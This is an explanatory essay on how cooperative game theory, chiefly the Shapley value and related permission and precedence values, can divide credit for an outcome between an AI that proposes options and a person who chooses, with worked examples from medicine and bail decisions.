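# Dividing credit between an AI that proposes and a person who chooses: the Shapley value and its alternatives

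## How can an outcome be divided between an AI that proposes and a person who chooses?

Cooperative game theory is the branch of mathematics that studies how groups divide what their members produce together. Its best-known rule of division is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. The rule gives each member the average of what that member adds to the others. Economists use it to split the costs of shared projects, and machine-learning researchers use it to measure how much each input contributed to a model's prediction.

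The rule also applies to a pair now common at work, an AI system that generates options and a person who picks one or rejects them all. The system is the AI proposer, the options it shows are the menu, and the person is the human selector. One can ask how much of the outcome, good or bad, to attribute to each. Few researchers have written about exactly this pair, so most of the answer has to come from general results on cooperative games.

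For example, an AI system might propose several treatments for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and a doctor might pick one. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested this arrangement in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, with 228 critical care physicians in the United States and cases in which the right treatment was hard to find. Some physicians saw a menu of the two or three treatments for which the system predicted the lowest risk of death, and others saw only its top recommendation. A panel of sepsis experts had scored every possible treatment beforehand. Physicians chose an optimal treatment in 47.1% of decisions without AI advice, 47.9% with the menu and 56.3% with the single recommendation, but neither difference from the unaided figure was statistically significant. If the physicians had followed the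 AI every time, only 31% or 32% of their decisions would have been optimal. The physicians therefore improved on the AI's advice, but these figures don't determine how much of the credit for the good decisions belongs to the AI.

Accountability is one reason to want such a number. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, simulated a clinician and an AI assistant treating a sepsis patient over many rounds. In one run the treatment failed, but the simulation showed it would have had an 82% chance of success if the clinician had overridden the AI at one particular step. Part of that difference would have come through the AI's later recommendations, which a clinician new to the system could hardly foresee. The researchers calculated that such a clinician would carry 73.5% of the blame for the action instead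 of all of it. Developers can also use the number to train teams of AI agents. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) describes a method in which each agent's reward includes an estimate of its Shapley value. An organisation that pays for both the AI system and the reviewer's time may also want to know what it gets from each.

### The four worths

Game theorists call the participants players, and any set of players a coalition. The worth of a coalition S, written v(S), is the value of the outcome when only the players in S take part. In the standard definition, which Algaba and van den Brink (2019) give in *The Shapley Value and Games with Hierarchies*, a cooperative game consists of the players and a list of these worths, and nothing else. For one human selector (H) and one AI proposer (A), the list has four entries:

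- v(none), the value of the outcome when neither takes part
- v(H), the value when the person works without the AI
- v(A), the value when the AI works without the person
- v(AH), the value when both take part

For any one patient, at most one of these values can be observed, usually v(AH). The others are estimates of what would have happened, and they depend on the baseline, which is the assumption about what happens when a player is absent.

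The worths must also be measured on a single scale. Shapley (1953), in *A value for n-person games*, assumed that value is objective and transferable, so that players can pass it between them like money. Assigning credit involves no such transfer, but someone still has to decide how to weigh, say, a longer life against a painful treatment before the calculation can start.

Suppose the outcome is a patient's health after a month, measured in points, with invented numbers. The patient would score 0 untreated (v(none) = 0), 2 with the doctor alone (v(H) = 2), 4 with the AI's top-ranked plan, unreviewed (v(A) = 4), and 10 if the AI drafts a menu and the doctor picks from it (v(AH) = 10). The combined score may be higher because the menu includes an excellent plan that the AI ranks only third but the doctor, who knows this patient, recognises.

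Textbooks usually set v(none), the worth of the empty coalition, to zero. Some patients recover without treatment, so the formulas here need to keep this term. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) also keeps it, so the amount to divide is the worth of the full team minus the worth of the empty coalition. For the doctor and the AI, that is v(AH) − v(none), or 10 points.

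### The Shapley value for two players

Imagine that the players join one at a time. Each player changes the worth on joining, and the size of the change, the player's marginal contribution, can depend on who is already there. The Shapley value of a player is the average of that player's marginal contributions over all the orders in which the players could join. Driessen (1991), in *A Survey of Consistency Properties in Cooperative Game Theory*, gives the formula for n players, which in words and symbols is:

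share of player i = the sum, over every coalition S that lacks i, of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here |S| is the number of players in S, and n! is the number of orders in which n players can join. The fraction in front is the proportion of those orders in which exactly the members of S join before i. The members of S can join in |S|! orders, and the players after i can join in (n − |S| − 1)! orders.

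With two players, only two coalitions lack the human: the empty one and the AI by itself. The fraction is 0! × 1! / 2! for the empty coalition and 1! × 0! / 2! for the AI, which is one half in both cases. The formula therefore shrinks to

human share = ½ [v(H) − v(none)] + ½ [v(AH) − v(A)]

AI share = ½ [v(A) − v(none)] + ½ [v(AH) − v(H)]

Adding the two lines cancels v(H) and v(A) and leaves v(AH) − v(none), so the shares always sum to exactly the amount to be divided. The calculation for the example is below.

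| Order of joining | The human adds | The AI adds |
|---|---|---|
| Human first, then AI | 2 − 0 = 2 | 10 − 2 = 8 |
| AI first, then human | 10 − 4 = 6 | 4 − 0 = 4 |
| Average (Shapley share) | 4 | 6 |

A little rearranging gives a form that is easier to think with. Call v(H) − v(none) the human's own effect and v(A) − v(none) the AI's own effect. Take both away from the total, and what remains is the joint effect, the part of the outcome that neither player produces alone:

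joint effect = v(AH) − v(A) − v(H) + v(none)

The human adds only their own effect when they join first, and also adds the joint effect when they join last. The average is their own effect plus half the joint effect, and the same is true for the AI. In the example, the joint effect is 10 − 4 − 2 + 0 = 4, so the human gets 2 + 2 = 4 and the AI gets 4 + 2 = 6.

Driessen calls a rule of this form "standard for two-person games", and his proof shows why each player gets half of the joint effect. He first subtracts from each coalition's value what its members would achieve alone. The doctor and the AI are then worth 0 apiece and 4 together, so their positions in the game are identical. A rule that treats identical players alike and hands out the whole amount must give each of them 2. Adding back what each would achieve alone gives shares of 4 and 6. Whether a joint effect has a correct division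 at all is a separate question. For larger groups, Algaba and van den Brink give the general version of the joint effect, the Harsanyi dividend, which is what a coalition produces beyond the dividends of all the smaller coalitions inside it. The Shapley value splits each dividend equally among the coalition's members.

A joint effect can also be negative. The physicians who saw a menu in the sepsis experiment are an example, if worth is measured as the percentage of optimal decisions. Then v(H) = 47.1, v(AH) = 47.9, and v(A) = 31.2, the rate for someone who always followed the menu. If v(none) is 0, because nobody picks a treatment, the joint effect is 47.9 − 31.2 − 47.1 = −30.4. The physicians' Shapley share is 31.9 percentage points and the AI's is 16.0. This calculation is illustrative, and Sivaraman and colleagues did not make it. The AI's share looks high, since showing the menu raised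 the physicians' rate by only 0.8 points, which could easily be chance. Nearly all of the AI's 16 points come from the other half of the formula, which counts what its advice would have achieved with no physician to weigh it.

### Leave-one-out contributions

People who ask what difference someone made usually have a simpler calculation in mind, which is the outcome with everyone present minus the outcome without that person. The result is called the leave-one-out contribution, or counterfactual impact. In the example, it is v(AH) − v(A) = 10 − 4 = 6 for the doctor and v(AH) − v(H) = 10 − 2 = 8 for the AI.

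Both numbers correctly measure what would be lost without that contributor. A hospital that switched off the AI would lose 8 points. But 6 and 8 add up to 14, and there are only 10 points to share. The excess of 4 is the joint effect, which the sum counts twice because each leave-one-out contribution includes all of it. With two players, the gap between that sum and the amount to divide always equals the joint effect.

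In *Shapley values*, Sempere (2019) describes two donors who each put $1,000 into a project that needs $2,000 and yields 15 units of benefit. The project fails without either donor, so each has a counterfactual impact of 15, and the impacts sum to 30, twice the project's benefit. In his other example, Newton and Leibniz invented calculus at about the same time. Either would have done it without the other, so each has a counterfactual impact of zero and neither gets credit for calculus. The Shapley value gives each donor 7.5 units and each mathematician half the credit.

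The mismatch can be large in a setting closer to that of a proposer and a selector. In the simulation by Triantafyllou and colleagues, an AI recommends one of eight treatments in each round, and a simulated clinician accepts or overrides it. The fit is close but not exact, because the AI offers a single recommendation rather than a menu. The researchers collected 8,728 alternative actions that would very probably have turned a failed treatment into a successful one. For each action, they measured how much of its effect ran through the later choices of the clinician alone, the AI alone, and both together. The single-party effects measure what each player contributes when acting alone, so they differ from leave-one-out contributions, but they fail to add up for the same reason. Their sum differed from the combined effect by as much as 95%, while the Shapley shares always added up to it.

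In practice, a method that starts from the Shapley formula can end up using a leave-one-out contribution instead. The training method in *Who Deserves the Reward?* credits a worker agent with the team's score minus the score with that agent removed. This takes less computation than the Shapley value, but the agents' credits need not add up to the team's score.

### Axioms for the division

Shapley derived his formula by stating three conditions that a division should meet and proving that only one rule meets them all. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value* shows that the first condition combined two requirements, which later writers usually separate. Hart (1990), in *Advances in Value Theory*, lists the resulting four as efficiency, symmetry, additivity and the null player condition.

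Efficiency means that the shares sum to the total, so the doctor's and the AI's shares add up to all 10 points. The nurse, the AI's developer and good luck get no share unless they are also players in the game.

Under symmetry, players who contribute identically get the same share. With two players, contributions are identical when v(H) equals v(A). If the doctor alone and the AI alone would do equally well, they split the outcome evenly, even though the doctor holds a medical licence and chooses last.

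A null player never changes the worth of any coalition by joining it, and receives nothing. The doctor is a null player only if both v(H) = v(none) and v(AH) = v(A). A rubber stamp, a human selector who approves every proposal, may well satisfy only the second equality. Suppose the doctor in the example instead approves the AI's top plan without scrutiny, and the pair reaches 4, the same as the AI alone. The doctor still receives a share of 1, because the doctor could have brought the patient to 2 without the AI.

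Additivity requires that if the same doctor and the same AI treat two patients, each one's shares of the two separate results add up to their share of the combined result. Hart points out that the condition also applies to averages. If two games are equally likely and only one will be played, a player's value beforehand is the average of that player's values in the two. One can therefore use expected worths when nobody knows how a treatment will turn out.

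For two players, these conditions allow only one division, which we can see by splitting the example into three smaller games. In the first, the outcome is 2 whenever the doctor takes part, so the AI is a null player and the doctor gets 2. In the second, the outcome is 4 whenever the AI takes part, so the AI gets 4. In the third, the outcome is 4 only if both take part, so symmetry and efficiency give them 2 each. The worths in the three games add up to those in the original, and the shares add up to 4 for the doctor and 6 for the AI. Any set of four worths can be split in the same way after subtracting v(none) from each.

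Young (1982), in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, derived the same formula from a different set of conditions, a result he published in a journal in 1985. He kept efficiency and symmetry but replaced additivity and the null player condition with the single condition that a player's share may depend only on that player's own marginal contributions. The Shapley value is again the only rule that qualifies. Young's general proof uses induction, but a short argument is enough for a pair. In the example, the doctor adds 2 when joining first and 6 when joining last. Suppose the doctor instead works with an exact equal, where each would achieve 2 alone and the two together achieve 8. The doctor again adds 2 or 6. The partners are interchangeable, so by symmetry and efficiency each must get 4. Since the doctor's share can depend only on the 2 and the 6, it must also be 4 when the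 partner is the AI.

Young stated his condition in a slightly stronger form, called strong monotonicity. If a player's marginal contributions all rise or stay the same, the player's share must not fall. Suppose the developer improves the AI, so that v(A) goes from 4 to 5 and v(AH) from 10 to 11. The doctor still adds 2 or 6 and keeps a share of 4, while the AI's share rises to 7. The doctor's percentage of the total falls, though, from 40% to about 36%.

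Unlike the Shapley value, its closest relative, the Banzhaf index, is not always efficient. It also averages a player's marginal contributions, but it gives every coalition the player could join the same weight, 1/2^(n−1), instead of counting orders of joining. With two players, both rules use a weight of one half, and *The Geometry of Cooperative Game Solutions* (2026) notes that they are identical on all two-player games. The doctor therefore gets 4 and the AI 6 under either rule. With three players, the results can differ. In an example from the textbook chapter *Cooperative Games*, a fighter, a wizard and a bard win 1,000 gold coins from a dragon, and their Shapley shares are 350, 450 and 200. The Banzhaf index, applied to the same worths, gives them 425, 525 and 275, a total of 1,225 coins, which is 225 more than they won.

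## What would each have achieved without the other?

The shares of 4 for the doctor and 6 for the AI depend on v(none), v(H) and v(A), three worths that nobody observed. These worths come from the baseline, and two reasonable baselines can give very different shares for the same treatment and recovery.

Rearranging the two-player formulas makes it clear how much depends on each number:

human share = ½ [v(AH) − v(none)] + ½ [v(H) − v(A)]

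AI share = ½ [v(AH) − v(none)] − ½ [v(H) − v(A)]

Whoever would have done better alone gets more than half of the total. The shares differ by exactly v(H) − v(A), which is 2 − 4 in the example, so the doctor gets 2 points fewer than the AI. Raising the estimate of v(A) by one point moves half a point from the doctor to the AI, and raising v(H) by one point does the reverse. A change in v(none) affects both players equally. If the patient would have reached 2 points untreated, there would be 8 points to divide, and the doctor would get 3 and the AI 5.

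Researchers who use the Shapley value to explain a model's predictions face the same problem. They can't just delete a feature, such as a person's height, so they replace it with a baseline value. According to *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022), the choice of baseline "heavily influences" the results, and a neutral value may not exist. Many researchers therefore use a distribution of baselines instead of a single one.

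### The choices for each worth

Under the automatic-execution baseline, the hospital carries out the AI's proposal if no doctor is there to review it. If the AI proposes a menu, the baseline also needs a rule for which option goes ahead. The hospital could carry out the AI's first choice, which gives v(A) = 4 as before, or pick an option at random. If the menu has three plans that would bring the patient to 4, 1 and 10 points, in the order the AI ranks them, a random pick is worth 5 on average. This is more than the AI's first choice because the AI ranked the best plan last. Under the approval baseline, the hospital carries out nothing without a doctor's consent, so v(A) = 0.

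What the doctor would achieve alone is just as unsettled. Without the AI, the doctor might leave the patient untreated (v(H) = 0), use their own plan (v(H) = 2) or go back to the older software that the AI replaced (v(H) = 5). The table gives the doctor's share and then the AI's for each combination. The numbers are invented. In every cell, the patient reaches 10 points and v(none) = 0.

| | No plan goes ahead without the doctor, v(A) = 0 | The AI's first choice goes ahead, v(A) = 4 | A random plan goes ahead, v(A) = 5 |
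|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone gives no treatment, v(H) = 0 | 5 and 5 | 3 and 7 | 2.5 and 7.5 |
| Doctor alone uses own plan, v(H) = 2 | 6 and 4 | 4 and 6 | 3.5 and 6.5 |
| Doctor alone uses older software, v(H) = 5 | 7.5 and 2.5 | 5.5 and 4.5 | 5 and 5 |

The doctor's share runs from a quarter of the total to three quarters.

The value of v(H) also depends on when the AI's absence begins. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, warn that people who work with AI advice may lose some of their skill over time. A doctor whose AI system fails this morning might therefore do worse than if the hospital had never bought it. The doctor's performance after the failure is the right v(H) for estimating the loss from an outage, while the performance expected if the hospital had never bought the system is the right one for judging the purchase.

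One can also replace an absent player instead of removing it. In *Collective eXplainable AI*, Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez (2021) compared three ways of doing this in a simple game where software agents harvest apples together. The absent agent either stood still, acted at random, or copied the actions of another trained agent in the team. The Shapley values from standing still and from copying differed by 73.1 reward units on average, in a game where the whole team earned about 450. The values from acting at random and from copying differed by only 20.5. They preferred to make the absent agent stand still, because an agent that moves at random does damage, such as stripping a tree so that it never bears apples again, and this distorts the estimate of what the agent contributes when it is present.

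For a doctor, the natural replacement is another doctor. Suppose the patient would reach 8 with the AI and an average doctor, 5 with this doctor and the older software, and 4 with an average doctor and the older software. These three numbers now serve as v(A), v(H) and v(none). Only 6 points remain to divide, and this doctor gets 1.5 of them and the AI 4.5. The doctor's share has fallen because it now measures how much better this doctor is than a typical colleague, which is closer to what a hospital wants to know when it decides whom to hire.

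If it is uncertain what would have happened, one can average over the possible baselines. Suppose the hospital was equally likely to have carried out the AI's first choice without review or to have done nothing. Then v(A) is 2, and by additivity each player's share is the average of their shares under the two baselines, which is 5. Averaging does not help when two people disagree about which question to ask, because the average of their baselines would not be the answer to either question.

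### The approval baseline and the rubber stamp

Moving from automatic execution to approval raises the doctor's share from 4 to 6 and lowers the AI's from 6 to 4, even though nobody in the hospital did anything differently. The doctor now adds 2 when joining first and all 10 when joining last, because the AI's plans have no effect until the doctor joins. The AI adds 0 when it joins first and 8 when it joins last.

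The effect is largest when the person approves everything. Suppose an AI proposes a plan worth 10 to such a person, who would have had no plan of their own. Then v(none) = v(H) = 0 and v(AH) = 10. Under automatic execution, v(A) is also 10, so the AI gets 10 and the person gets 0. Under the approval baseline, v(A) is 0, so each gets 5.

The approval baseline always gives the person at least half of the total, unless they would do harm by acting alone. Because v(A) equals v(none), the person's share minus the AI's is v(H) − v(none), the person's own effect. If the AI's plan were worth 1,000 instead of 10, the person who approves everything would get 500.

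This result is defensible because the plan needed consent, the person could have refused, and the patient would have got nothing if either party had been missing. In that respect the AI and the person are like Sempere's two donors, who each get half the credit. The main objection is that a signature is much easier to replace than a plan. If another employee would have signed just as readily, replacing the person with a typical substitute leaves the outcome at 10, and the share falls back to 0. The approval baseline credits whoever holds the right to consent, as if nobody else could have held it.

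The automatic-execution baseline also has a weakness. A careful reviewer who reads every proposal and approves this one because it is good has the same four worths as the rubber stamp, and so also gets 0. The two differ only in what they do with bad proposals, so a fair comparison has to include cases in which the AI is wrong. In those cases, whether a veto earns any credit also depends on the baseline.

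### Games with permission structures

Game theorists worked out the mathematics of the approval baseline for human organisations. *Games with permission structures* (Gilles, Owen and van den Brink, 1991) adds a permission structure, which lists who needs whose consent, to an ordinary cooperative game. No two players can each need the other's consent. For the doctor and the AI, the only entry is that the AI needs the doctor's consent.

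The calculation has three steps.

1. Find the feasible coalitions, which Gilles and his co-authors call autonomous. A coalition is feasible if it includes every superior of each of its members. The doctor alone is feasible, and so is the pair, but the AI alone is not.
2. Build the restricted game. Each coalition now gets the original worth of the largest feasible coalition inside it. For the AI alone that is the empty coalition, so its worth drops from 4 to 0. The other worths stay at 0, 2 and 10.
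3. Calculate the Shapley value of the restricted game. The result is the permission value, which is 6 for the doctor and 4 for the AI.

For one person and one AI, the permission value is therefore the same as the Shapley value under the approval baseline. Gilles and colleagues prove that, in the restricted game, a coalition's Harsanyi dividend belongs to that coalition together with all its superiors. So the 4 points that the AI could produce alone become a joint product of the pair, and each player gets 2.

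Their opening example involves a seller and two possible buyers. The seller values an object at $10, the first buyer at $20 and the second at $30. A coalition that includes the seller is worth the highest value any member places on the object, and a coalition without the seller is worth nothing. The Shapley value gives the seller 21 2/3 dollars, the first buyer 1 2/3 and the second buyer 6 2/3. Now suppose that the seller has only the right to use the object, while the first buyer owns it and has to consent to any sale. A coalition without the first buyer is then also worth nothing. The seller and the first buyer now get 13 1/3 dollars each, and the second buyer gets 3 1/3. The first buyer's share is eight times as large, although this buyer values the object the same as before. The second buyer's share falls by half because the seller, their only trading partner, now needs the first buyer's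 permission.

A result about firms is closer to the rubber-stamp case. Gilles and colleagues put all the productive players at the bottom of a hierarchy, under managers who produce nothing but whose consent the workers need. They find that each manager can claim at least the average value of the productive players below them. In their numerical example, two workers produce 1 unit each separately and 5 units together, and four managers sit above them at various levels. The two workers get about 1.6 units between them, and the managers share the other 3.4. The top manager gets more than anyone else. By the same analysis, a sole productive worker with one superior keeps exactly half of what they produce, which matches the 5 and 5 split between the AI and the person who approves everything.

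The conditions behind the permission value make it clearer why it treats unproductive managers so well. The list in Algaba and van den Brink keeps efficiency but weakens the null player condition. A player is certain to get nothing only if neither they nor anyone below them contributes anything. The person who approves everything is a null player in the original game, but the AI below them is productive, so this condition no longer excludes them from a share. Another condition, structural monotonicity, requires that a superior get at least as much as each player directly below them, as long as no player's arrival ever lowers the worth of a coalition. Someone who thinks that an AI could deserve more credit than the person who approves its plans has to reject this condition. (The precedence value, a different rule for hierarchies, restricts the orders in which players may join instead of the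 coalitions that can act.)

Consent can also pass down a chain. Suppose a head of department oversees the doctor, the doctor oversees the AI, and only the AI produces anything, a plan worth 10. In the model of Gilles and colleagues, the doctor can't give valid consent unless the head of department also takes part, so all three are necessary and each gets 3 1/3. Van den Brink and Dietz (2014), in *Games with a Local Permission Structure*, separate authority from the production of value. In their model, a player needs permission to produce something but not to give consent to the players directly below. The head of department then gets 0, and the doctor and the AI get 5 each. Which model fits depends on whether the doctor's signature is enough by itself. The two models give the same split when there is only one person and one AI.

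### Judgement and authority

For a pair, the person's share under the approval baseline equals their share under automatic execution plus ½ [v(A) − v(none)]. The added term is credit for the right to withhold consent, since it depends only on what the AI's plan would have achieved without review. In the main example, the doctor gets 6 points, of which 2 come from this right, while all 5 of the rubber stamp's points come from it.

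A hospital that wants to know how much its reviewers' judgement adds should therefore compare against automatic execution. The most direct measure is the leave-one-out contribution, v(AH) − v(A), because the Shapley share also gives the doctor some credit for the plan they would have made alone. If the hospital wants to know how well doctors choose among the options, a random pick from the menu is a better comparison, because it removes the AI's ranking as well as the doctor's choice. In the example, the doctor improves on the random pick by 5 points and on the AI's first choice by 6.

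The approval baseline suits questions about power and dependence, such as how much a party stands to lose if the person with the right to consent refuses. It is a poor guide to whether the review is worth paying for. Under this baseline, the person's leave-one-out contribution is v(AH) − v(none), the entire outcome, whether they review the proposal expertly or approve it without reading it.

The law alone doesn't settle which baseline to use. In bail hearings, for instance, a judge has to make the decision, so an algorithm's recommendation would never take effect by itself. The approval baseline therefore accurately describes what would happen without the judge. But it doesn't show whether the judge decides better than the algorithm would have, which a legislature considering a change in the rules needs to know.

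### Measuring the worths

No experiment can treat the same patient four times. Researchers can instead estimate average worths over many similar cases, so the resulting shares are averages too. Heuillet and colleagues note this limit in their own work, where the Shapley values describe an agent's contribution over many games and can't explain any single action.

These values are easiest to measure when the right answers are already known. Berger and colleagues analysed ten such datasets, covering more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting false headlines. In each dataset, v(H) can be people's accuracy without advice, v(AH) their accuracy with advice, and v(A) the AI's accuracy on the same cases, assuming its answers are carried out automatically. Across all ten, the AI was right 77% of the time. It gave a single judgement in these studies,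 so a study of menus would also need a rule for which option counts as the AI's own.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), a review of such comparisons, found that on average people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two working alone. Where the AI is the better of the two, v(AH) is lower than v(A), so the person's leave-one-out contribution is negative under the automatic-execution baseline. Under the approval baseline, the same person would still get at least half of the credit, as long as they would do no worse acting alone than if nobody acted.

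A judge who requires cash bail never learns whether that person would have committed a crime if released without it. Statisticians call this missing evidence the selective labels problem. It also affects choices from a menu, since only the chosen option has an outcome. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, found a partial way around it in a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, with 1,891 first arrests. The trial randomized whether the judge saw an algorithm's recommendation to require cash bail or to release the person without it.

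The researchers cannot observe needless demands for cash bail in either group. But because the assignment was random, both groups should include the same proportion of people who would have stayed out of trouble. Each of them either went free without cash bail, which is observable, or had to pay needlessly. If the recommendations lead the judge to release 3 percentage points more of these people, needless demands must have fallen by 3 points. The trial therefore measures v(AH) − v(H), but not either value separately. This does not matter for the Shapley value, since adding the same amount to all four worths leaves the shares unchanged.

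The algorithm never decided a case alone, so v(A) is harder to estimate. When the judge and the algorithm agree, their decisions have the same result. Without seeing the recommendations, the judge disagreed with them in slightly more than 30% of cases, and for some of these the result of the algorithm's decision is unknown. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore calculated the highest and lowest values of v(A) that the data allow. This range is narrower when the judge and the algorithm agree more often, and the range for each player's share is half as wide. In this interim analysis, the recommendations did not significantly improve the judge's decisions, and the algorithm alone did worse than the judge, mainly because it would have required cash bail from more people who didn't need it. The method also works for systems that weren't in the trial. The researchers tested a large language model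 on the same cases, and it also did worse than the judge.

In such a setting, there is no obvious way to measure v(none), the worth of the empty coalition. Someone has to decide whether an arrested person goes free, so v(none) has to be set by a convention, such as treating it as the result of releasing everybody. This choice doesn't affect the difference between the two shares.

Trials of this kind also assume that a recommendation in one case does not influence the next. If a judge learns from the algorithm and uses that knowledge in hearings without it, v(H) no longer measures how well a judge does who has never used the system. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions* (2025) points out that most studies also treat a judge's readiness to follow recommendations as fixed. That readiness may change as people get used to a system, in which case v(AH) from a short trial may be out of date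 a year later.

Many organisations have not run a trial but do have a log of which proposals people accepted and which they overrode. If the AI's first choice would be carried out automatically without the person, then a person who accepts it changes nothing in that case. Their leave-one-out contribution is therefore the proportion of cases they override multiplied by the average gain from an override. Someone who overrides 10 proposals in 100 and gains 6 points each time adds 0.6 points per case. The gain is hard to estimate because nobody observes how the rejected proposal would have turned out.

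In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang developed methods to compare judges' bail decisions with an algorithm's. They found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. An average over all the judges would have hidden this minority, which is a reason to calculate the shares separately for each reviewer where the data allow.

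Override logs contain much less information about v(H). A person who accepts a proposal might have done the same thing without it, or something quite different. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a period when bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. In cases that could have gone either way, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40%. Many acceptances in a log may therefore be decisions the person would not have made alone. An organisation that likewise introduced a system for some cases before others can estimate v(H) by comparing the two groups.

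A simpler remedy is to ask people for their own decision before they see the AI's, which gives an independent judgement from each party on every case. Berger and colleagues recommend keeping the judgements independent to improve accuracy as well. In their procedure, a second person breaks the tie whenever the first person and the AI disagree. This procedure was more accurate than ordinary AI advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

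However, asking doctors for their own plans first could change the v(AH) being measured. When the AI's advice contradicted people's initial judgement in these datasets, they adopted it in only 34% of cases when it was right, and kept their own answer in 80% of cases when it was wrong. People who have already written down a plan may be even slower to give it up, so a hospital that normally shows the menu straight away should collect doctors' own plans in only a random sample of cases.

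## Who gets the credit when the result is good?

Three patterns of worths show how much the rules can differ. In the first, both the person and the AI are necessary. In the second, either alone would have been enough. In the third, the result is good but would have been better without the person. The table gives invented worths for each pattern, with the main example for comparison. Where a cell has two numbers, the person's comes first. The last column gives the precedence value, which counts only the orders of joining that a hierarchy allows. Here, the AI must join before the person.

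| | v(none), v(H), v(A), v(AH) | Shapley value | Leave-one-out | Precedence value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both are necessary | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 |
| Either is enough | 0, 10, 10, 10 | 5 and 5 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 10 |
| The person lowers the result | 50, 70, 90, 75 | 2.5 and 22.5 | −15 and 5 | −15 and 40 |
| Main example | 0, 2, 4, 10 | 4 and 6 | 6 and 8 | 6 and 4 |

### Both necessary, or either enough

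Suppose an AI searches for a week and produces twenty treatment plans. Only one would help the patient, and the AI ranks it last. The doctor has no plan of their own but recognises the good one within seconds. There would be no plan without the AI, and the hospital would carry out the useless top-ranked plan if the doctor weren't there to choose. The whole outcome, which counts as 1, is therefore a joint effect, and the Shapley value gives each half.

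The split would be the same if the AI had searched for a second and the doctor had needed a month of tests to choose. The formula has no term for effort or difficulty, which is also why the rubber stamp gets half under the approval baseline. One can include effort by subtracting its cost from the worths, but this doesn't reward whoever worked harder. If the AI's search costs 0.2, then v(A) is −0.2, because the hospital pays for the search and gets nothing useful, and v(AH) is 0.8. The doctor still gets 0.5, but the AI's share drops to 0.3, so the AI bears the whole cost of its search.

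Now suppose that the diagnosis is obvious, and that either the doctor or the AI alone would have brought the patient to 10 points. Each has a leave-one-out contribution of zero and gets half of the Shapley credit, as with Newton and Leibniz. A hospital can use the zero to decide whether to drop the doctor or the AI, but it can't add the two zeros to decide whether to drop both, because the patient would then lose 10 points.

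Complete overlap is an extreme case. Suppose the doctor and the AI each miss one diagnosis in ten, independently, and the pair succeeds whenever either of them does. The expected worths are then 9 for the doctor alone, 9 for the AI alone and 9.9 for the pair. Each has a Shapley share of 4.95 and a leave-one-out contribution of 0.9, which is the value of having one as a backup for the other. This assumes that the doctor can tell who is right when they disagree, but people often can't.

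### When the person makes the result worse

Suppose the task is to say whether a scan shows a tumour, and half of the scans do. Worth, written v, is the percentage of scans judged correctly. Someone who gives the same answer every time is right 50% of the time, so v(none) is 50. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) define the baseline for such tasks as the best result that a fixed decision can achieve with no information about the case. The doctor alone is right 70% of the time and the AI alone 90%. When the AI proposes an answer and the doctor accepts or overrides it, they are right 75% of the time.

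Removing the doctor would add 15 points, but the doctor's Shapley share is positive:

½ × (70 − 50) + ½ × (75 − 90) = 10 − 7.5 = 2.5

The first term describes a hospital without the AI, where the doctor would be 20 points better than a fixed answer. The second describes a hospital that already has the AI, where the doctor makes the results worse. The formula weights them equally, although only the second matters in deciding whether this hospital should keep the doctor in the process.

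The AI also loses credit for the doctor's overrides. If the doctor had accepted every answer, the pair would have been right 90% of the time, and the shares would have been 10 points for the doctor and 30 for the AI. The overrides lower the pair's accuracy by 15 points, and each share falls by 7.5. This seems unfair to the AI if the doctor was careless, but the formula can't distinguish that case from one in which the AI presented its correct answers so badly that a careful doctor couldn't trust them, because the four worths are the same in both.

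A person's share turns negative only when the loss they cause exceeds what they would have gained alone. Here the doctor would have gained 20 points alone, so the pair's accuracy would have to fall below 70%. That limit depends on v(none). If 60% of the scans showed a tumour, a fixed answer would be right 60% of the time, and with the other worths unchanged the doctor's share would be −2.5. The doctor's leave-one-out contribution is −15 in both versions, yet the share changes sign, so the sign of a Shapley share is a poor guide to whether someone helps or harms.

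### Does it matter that the AI moves first?

The AI draws up the menu before the person chooses from it, but the Shapley value gives half the weight to the order in which the person joins first. In 1992, Faigle and Kern proposed a rule, the precedence value, that leaves such orders out. As Algaba and van den Brink describe it, a hierarchy lists who stands above whom, and a player may join only after everyone below them. A player's precedence value is their average marginal contribution over the remaining orders.

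With the doctor above the AI, only one order remains, so there is nothing to average:

human share = v(AH) − v(A)

AI share = v(A) − v(none)

In the main example, the doctor gets 6 points and the AI gets 4. When both are necessary, the AI adds nothing by joining first, so the person gets all the credit. If the hierarchy is reversed and the person joins first, the doctor gets only 2 points in the main example, and the person gets nothing when both are necessary.

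Whoever joins last gets the entire joint effect instead of half of it, which helps them if the effect is positive and hurts them if it is negative. When either party alone would have been enough, the joint effect is −10, so the person who joins last gets nothing.

The permission value also gives a split of 6 and 4 in the main example, but this is a coincidence. If the AI's unreviewed plan were worth 5 instead of 4, the precedence value would give the AI and the person 5 each, while the permission value would stay at 6 and 4. Under the approval baseline, the AI-first order would give the person all 10 points.

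There are some good reasons to follow the actual order. The AI produced its menu before the person chose, and this person may never work without one. Faigle and Kern define worths only for the coalitions that can form under the hierarchy, so with the AI first we don't need to know v(H), which is often hard to estimate. The shares still add up to the total. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) points out that this is true of any weighted average over orders, and that additivity and the null player condition also hold.

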